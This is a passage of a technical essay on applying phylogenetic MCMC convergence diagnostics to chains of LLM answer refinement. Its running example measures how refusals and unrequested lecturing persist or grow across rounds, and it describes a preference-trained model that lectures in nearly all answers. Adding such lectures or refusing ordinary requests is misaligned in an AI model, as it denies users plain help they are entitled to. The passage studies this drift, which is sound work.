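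*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers another explanation. Suppose the model repeats the observed rate, predicting 70 heads in 100 flips after seeing seven in ten. The number of heads then drifts at random until it reaches zero or ten, where it stays. A chain that starts with seven heads ends at ten with probability 0.7, regardless of the model's prior about coins.

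Cui and Yu tested this by varying the starting number of heads from zero to ten. The final distribution for GPT-4o mini depended on the start, as this explanation predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B produced the same distribution from every start, and it was not concentrated at both extremes. Cui and Yu did not rerun GPT-4, so its result remains ambiguous. A developer who ran GPT-4o mini only from five heads would have seen a stable, symmetric distribution and no sign that it came from the starting point.

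*The phylogeography of Indoplanorbis exustus*, a study of a freshwater snail, warns that the default starting tree in a popular program can draw every run towards the same wrong solution, and that the usual comparisons between runs may not detect it. In refinement, the drafting model's usual style is a default that can have the same effect.

### Choosing the summaries

The judge's score, the obvious summary to record, may settle long before other features do. Its counterpart for evolutionary trees is the likelihood, which measures how well a tree explains the genetic data. Magee et al. note that the likelihood can mix well even when the sampled trees do not.

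Harrington, Wishingrad and Thomson (2020), in *Properties of Markov Chain Monte Carlo Performance across Many Empirical Alignments*, examined more than 18,000 analyses of real data. According to Kelly, Ryder and Clarté (2021), in *Lagged couplings diagnose Markov chain Monte Carlo phylogenetic inference*, every numerical parameter had an effective sample size above 200 in 98.8% of these analyses. A comparison of the trees between independent chains met its usual threshold in only 37.5%. That threshold is a convention, and some of the other analyses may have missed it only narrowly, but Harrington and colleagues found that this comparison was the most likely to detect a failure.

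The developer therefore needs summaries of the text itself. Biologists turn trees into numbers mainly by recording whether each possible grouping of species is present or by measuring the distance to a reference tree. *On estimating the effective sample size of phylogenetic trees* (Klawitter, Berling and colleagues, 2026) compared several such summaries with new ones based on a fitted probability model. The new ones did about as well as the old ones but no better, so the paper recommends one simple method of each kind.

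For answers, the developer can ask a judge model whether each text refuses, lectures, contains objectionable material or recommends involving an authority such as the local council. The developer can also easily add length and a few coordinates of an embedding, a list of numbers representing a text's meaning. The distance to a reference is also useful, but the result can depend on the choice of distance measure and reference.

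In *On the importance of assessing topological convergence in Bayesian phylogenetic inference*, Brusselmans, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a published study of 1,610 Ebola genomes that had pooled three independent runs. When they measured distance by the groupings that two trees did not share, the runs were clearly separate, but when they used the lengths of the paths between the tips of each tree, the runs looked identical. In an HIV study, distances between all pairs of trees separated the two runs, but distances from the first sampled tree did not. A developer should therefore measure each answer's distance from all three starting texts, in both wording and meaning.

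### Why four drafts are too few for R-hat

The four successive versions of each answer that a developer already has are unsuitable for R-hat because they are too similar to show how much a chain varies. If the chains are at equilibrium, with the lecturing probabilities from the earlier two-state example, all four versions have the same tone in 95% of chains, so the variance within those chains is zero. Four versions then contain about as much information about the average as 1.06 independent ones.

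R-hat would then be about 3.5 for many such chains, even though they have mixed perfectly. Objectionable content changes much faster, but R-hat would still be about 1.1 or 1.2, depending on the version of the formula. The test would therefore raise a false alarm for both features. Comparing groups of independent chains at a single round avoids this because it doesn't use within-chain variation.

### Comparing the start groups

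At each chosen round, the developer compares the start groups within each prompt and then averages the differences over the 50 prompts. The table gives the expected gaps, in percentage points, for three features in the example, each measured between two starts that differ completely at round 0. The refining model turns nearly every refusal into an answer in the first round but often leaves the lecture in.

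| Round | Objectionable content (compliant and human starts) | Lecturing (refusal and human starts) | Advice to involve an authority (human and compliant starts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 95 | 99.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 81 | 98 |
| 8 | 0 | 66 | 96 |
| 24 | 0 | 29 | 89 |

With 400 chains in each group, chance alone can produce a gap of up to seven points at the 95% level for a feature present in half the answers, or three points for one present in 5%. Klawitter and colleagues describe a similar calculation for trees, in which the threshold for each grouping of species depends on its frequency. At round 4, the other two features clearly fail, but objectionable content passes because its interval runs from about −4 to 6 points.

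The start's effects on different prompts can cancel out in the average. If the refusal start adds 40 points of lecturing on half of the prompts and removes 40 on the other half, the average gap is zero. The developer should therefore also average the squared gaps and check the result with a permutation test, which involves randomly reassigning the start labels among each prompt's chains and recomputing the average about 1,000 times. If the start has no influence, the real labels are no different from random ones, so an average from the real labels that is larger than 95% of the shuffled averages is evidence of dependence on the start.

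### Testing whole texts

A list of features can omit the one that matters, so the developer should also compare the texts as a whole. One way is to train a classifier to predict which start an answer came from, as in the R* test. Lambert and Vehtari recommend two methods based on decision trees, and found that random forests worked better with more than a few variables. Both methods can also rank the variables by importance, which helps the developer find the cause of a failure.

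The developer can split the data in two valid ways, which detect different kinds of dependence. If the classifier trains on 35 prompts and is tested on the other 15, it can learn only patterns common to many prompts, such as a lecturing tone. In this example, it could identify the refusal start about 91% of the time at round 4, compared with 50% by guessing. If it trains on some chains from every prompt and is tested on the remaining chains, it can also learn details specific to one prompt, such as a lasting mention of the dog's food.

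A kernel two-sample test needs no training. Here "kernel" has a different meaning from the rule that generates a chain, and refers to a function k(x, y) that measures the similarity of two texts. For answers from starts A and B, the statistic is

D = average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k between A and B,

leaving out comparisons of a text with itself. If the two groups have the same distribution, D is zero on average. Suppose the average similarity is 0.82 within A, 0.80 within B and 0.74 between them. D is then 0.14, and shuffling the start labels within each prompt shows how often chance alone would give a value that large. This application to refinement is a derivation, and the test can detect only differences that affect the similarity measure.

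Biologists have adapted R-hat in a similar way. *Quantifying MCMC Exploration of Phylogenetic Tree Space* (2014) replaces the variance with the average squared distance between pairs of trees, because there is no average tree from which to measure deviations.

### From the gap to a number of rounds

Once the fastest changes have died away, the gap at round t is roughly g λ^t, where λ is the fraction of the gap that survives each round. For lecturing, rounds 8 and 24 give

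λ = (0.292/0.663)^(1/16) = 0.95.

The number of rounds needed to reduce a full gap to 1% is log(0.01)/log(λ). For lecturing, the estimate is 90 rounds, with a 95% range of roughly 70 to 120 from sampling error. For objectionable content, λ is 0.3 and four rounds are enough. For advice to involve an authority, λ is 0.995 and the estimate is about 900 rounds, so the developer should treat the chains as trapped.

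Fitting the curve to the first few rounds can greatly underestimate the number of rounds needed. Suppose half of the gap shrinks by a factor of 0.3 each round and half by a factor of 0.95. Reducing the gap to 1% takes 77 rounds, but 62.5% of it remains after the first round, and extrapolating from that predicts only ten.

A small gap at one round is also weak evidence of convergence if the rate is unknown. Zhu and Griffiths judged convergence with the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two samples. For everyday quantities, their estimates ranged from two rounds for a man's lifespan to 11 for a film's box-office takings. For coin flips the estimate was one round, although the paper describes the distribution as moving gradually towards the two extremes. The test probably missed this change because it mainly detects a shift of the whole distribution up or down. The chains started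 at 30%, 50% and 70% heads, so they could spread out in both directions without such a shift.

### Odd and even rounds

The gap can also change sign from one round to the next. Suppose every draft is in prose, and each round turns prose into a bulleted list, or a list into prose, with probability 0.9. The share of lists after each of the first five rounds is then 90%, 18%, 76%, 30% and 66%. A developer who stops after five rounds instead of four would more than double the share of answers with lists.

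In this case λ is 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the developer should fit the size of the gap and record its sign separately. The cycle shrinks to 1% of its original size in 21 rounds. Comparing rounds 4 and 5 shows whether the cycle affects the planned dataset, and comparing rounds 23 and 24 shows whether it lasts. The shares can stay constant while individual chains alternate out of step with one another, so the developer should also measure the edit distance between versions two rounds apart.

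If the only problem is a cycle, choosing between four and five rounds for each prompt with the coin toss suggested earlier brings the share of lists to 48%, close to its limit of 50%.

### Coupling two chains with shared noise

All these tests depend on particular summaries or similarity measures. When the developer controls the sampling, as with an open-weight model, coupled chains can give a bound that covers every property of the text. The method below is derived for language models, but nobody appears to have tested it on refinement.

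A model can sample a token by adding a separate random number from a Gumbel distribution to each possible token's log-probability and choosing the token with the largest total. This selects each token with its correct probability. To couple two chains, the developer uses the same random numbers in both. Suppose one chain gives the word "council" a probability of 0.6 and "police" 0.4, while the other gives each 0.5. With shared numbers, the chains choose the same word 90% of the time, compared with 50% for independent sampling.

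The developer starts one chain from the compliant draft and the other from the human answer, uses the same noise in both chains for the critiques and revisions, and records when the two texts become identical. The chains remain identical from then on. The proportion of pairs that still differ after round t estimates an upper bound on the total variation distance between the two chains' distributions at that round. If 30 of 200 pairs still differ after 12 rounds, the estimated bound is 0.15, with a standard error of 0.025.

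Chains that produce long answers may almost never meet. Even if the chains agree on each token with probability 0.99, all 200 tokens of an answer match only 13% of the time. An extra word near the beginning also pairs every later word with different random numbers. Kelly and colleagues had a similar problem with trees, whose internal branching points have arbitrary labels. Before each coupled step, they gave matching labels to the parts that two trees had in common, so that the shared randomness changed the same part of both. Without this relabelling, the chains did not meet reliably. For text, the developer could start a new set of shared random numbers at each sentence, so that an extra word affects only the sentence that contains it.

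Chains may fail to meet because the coupling is poor, even if the starting point does not matter. The method is most promising for short answers and for prompts where most chains settle on one text.

### One more round

A developer with a finished dataset can test it without any new starts. At equilibrium, another round of refinement changes individual answers but leaves their distribution the same. The developer takes a random sample of stored answers, refines each one once more with the original model and prompt, and compares every answer with its new version.

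Suppose 10% of the original drafts lectured, so 23% of the answers lecture after four rounds. In a sample of 2,000, about 62 answers gain a lecture in the extra round and five lose one. If gains and losses were equally likely, their difference would have a standard deviation of about eight, so a difference of 57 is strong evidence that the dataset was not at equilibrium. The extra round also removes objectionable content from about 179 answers and adds it to 170, a difference well within chance.

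Comparing each answer with the next version of the same answer makes the test much more sensitive. The share of lectures rises by only 2.9 points, which would be barely detectable with two unrelated samples of 2,000. The same counts give a rough forecast of where the share will level off. A plain answer gains a lecture with probability 0.04 and a lecturing one loses it with probability 0.01, so if these rates stay constant, the limit is near 80%. But because only five answers lost a lecture, the limit could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

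The test cannot detect trapped chains. If almost no round changes whether a response includes advice about involving an authority, the share of responses with that advice stays the same, whether it started at 10% or 90% in the drafts. The warning from Decelle and colleagues about data that survive a few steps applies here, so a dataset also needs to pass the comparison of starts.

The developer can apply the same test to the distilled model by sampling its answers and refining them once. The direction of the drift shows whether the model lectures more or less often than it would at equilibrium. A model trained on the fourth round should show the same drift towards lecturing as the dataset. A model trained on preference pairs may already lecture more often than at equilibrium. If 99.3% of its answers lecture, as in the earlier DPO example with β = 0.5, one round removes a lecture from about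 20 of 2,000 answers and adds one to about one.

### Checking the limit from outside

People who don't know which start or round each answer came from should rate a sample of late answers to check whether the equilibrium follows the principles. In the example, about 29 of 200 answers from round 24 would be objectionable, even though this feature passed the convergence test.

For a slow feature, the different starts can bound the equilibrium before the chains reach it. At round 24, the share of answers that lecture is 57% from the human start and 86% from the refusal start. In a two-state model with λ between 0 and 1, each share moves steadily towards equilibrium, so the equilibrium share must lie between 57% and 86%. The developer can already conclude that most answers will lecture at equilibrium.

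Fast convergence does not show that the limit is correct. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, used two Markov chain methods to find which colours GPT-4 associates with objects such as lemons and lavender. They ran four chains of 500 steps for each object and accepted an R-hat of 1.1 or below. The method in which GPT-4 filled in a missing colour value typically converged within ten steps. The method in which it chose between two colours was much slower. The slower method gave the distribution closest to people's colour choices for four of the six objects, and the faster method did so for only one.

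### False alarms

Comparing ten summaries across three pairs of starts and 24 rounds takes 720 comparisons. Even if the start had no influence, about 36 of them would be significant at the 5% level. The developer can avoid most of these false alarms by choosing round 4 as the main test in advance, which leaves 30 comparisons. Using a threshold of 0.05/30 for each keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but raises the smallest detectable gap to about 11 points for a feature present in half the answers. When the summaries overlap, comparing the largest of the 30 gaps with the largest in each shuffled dataset loses less statistical power.

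Averaging everything has the opposite fault. Biologists often calculate how much each grouping's frequency varies between chains, average this over all groupings, and accept a result below 0.01. Suppose two chains agree exactly on nine groupings, while the tenth appears in 60% of trees in one chain and 50% in the other. The average is 0.007, so the chains pass despite a difference of ten points. In *An interpretable single-number summary of split-based convergence*, the blogger afmagee finds no real substitute for plotting the frequencies in one chain against those in the other. A developer could likewise plot each feature's share from one start against its share from another.

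### Misses

The sample of prompts can miss a rare problem. If chains are trapped on only 2% of prompts, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including no trapped prompts. When the sample does include one, eight chains per start are enough to find it. If all eight chains from one start give a piece of advice and none from another start do, a split that complete has about a 1 in 6,400 probability of occurring by chance, which is still significant after correcting for testing 50 prompts.

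Errors by the judge model also hide dependence. A judge that mislabels 10% of answers in each direction reduces every gap by a fifth, so the lecturing gap at round 4 would appear as 65 points instead of 81. These errors don't affect the estimate of λ if the error rate is the same in every round.

Finally, many short chains may agree because none has had time to reach a different region. Brusselmans and colleagues therefore recommend a few long runs over many short ones. More chains do not always reveal the problem. Kelly and colleagues cite experiments on trees with several separate clusters in which even eight chains were too few. Refinement needs many chains to measure shares accurately, but the developer can add a few long ones. Running two chains from each start on ten of the prompts for 100 rounds would take 12,000 calls.

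### Cost

| Test | Refinement calls | Judge calls | Share of the dataset's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more round on 2,000 answers | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4% |
| 1,200 chains to round 4 | 9,600 | 1,200 | 6% |
| The same chains to round 24, judged at eight rounds | 57,600 | 9,600 | 37% |

These figures count every call equally and assume that one judge call returns all the yes-or-no summaries. They exclude the human ratings and the 50 human answers. A developer can begin with the two tests that need fewer calls and extend the chains only if some feature fails. The one-more-round test needs finished answers, so the developer should run it on a pilot of 2,000 prompts before generating the rest.

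For some questions, a developer can avoid chains by inferring a model's preferences from the probabilities it gives to a fixed list of answers, as Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) do in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. In one test, they asked models to guess the shift used to encode a random string of letters. All 26 shifts were equally plausible, yet each model had its own preferences. The method needs no convergence check, but it works only when the possible answers can be listed.

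### When a dataset fails

More rounds help only if λ is small enough and the limit is acceptable. In the example, reducing the lecturing gap to 1% would take 86 extra rounds on every prompt, or 3.4 million calls, and would produce a dataset in which about 80% of answers lecture. Changing the refinement prompt is better, but the developer then has to repeat the tests.

If the chains are trapped, the initial drafts determine the result, so the developer can choose them to shape it. Using drafts from several models, or a fixed proportion of human answers, would let the developer control the mix of advice. The developer could also discard the current text with some probability each round and start again from a new draft. At a probability of 0.3, any particular draft's influence falls below 1% within 13 rounds. The equilibrium would still depend on the model that writes the new drafts, including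 its faults.

An accept-or-reject step can give the chain a stated target distribution if the developer can calculate the probability of proposing each move and its reverse. The step doesn't free a trapped chain, and rejected proposals usually slow the chain further.

The remaining option is to publish the dataset with a description of how it depends on the procedure. The description would name the drafting model, the refining model, the prompt, the decoding settings and the number of rounds. It would also give the gap between starts for each feature. In the example, it would state that the answers come from round 4 and that the share of answers that lecture differs by 81 points between the refusal and human starts. Anyone who later changes the drafting model would know to expect a different dataset.

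Biologists already report such results routinely. *Early–middle Permian Mediterranean gorgonopsian suggests an equatorial origin of therapsids*, a study of a fossil predator, lists three convergence measures with their thresholds. *Innovative Bayesian and Parsimony Phylogeny of Dung Beetles* set a threshold of 0.01 and a limit of 30 days, and labelled every analysis above that threshold as not converged. In *Phylogeny of Bacterial and Archaeal Genomes Using Conserved Genes*, the chains were still at 0.16 or above after about 18 months of processor time, and the researchers reported the figure and abandoned that part of the analysis.
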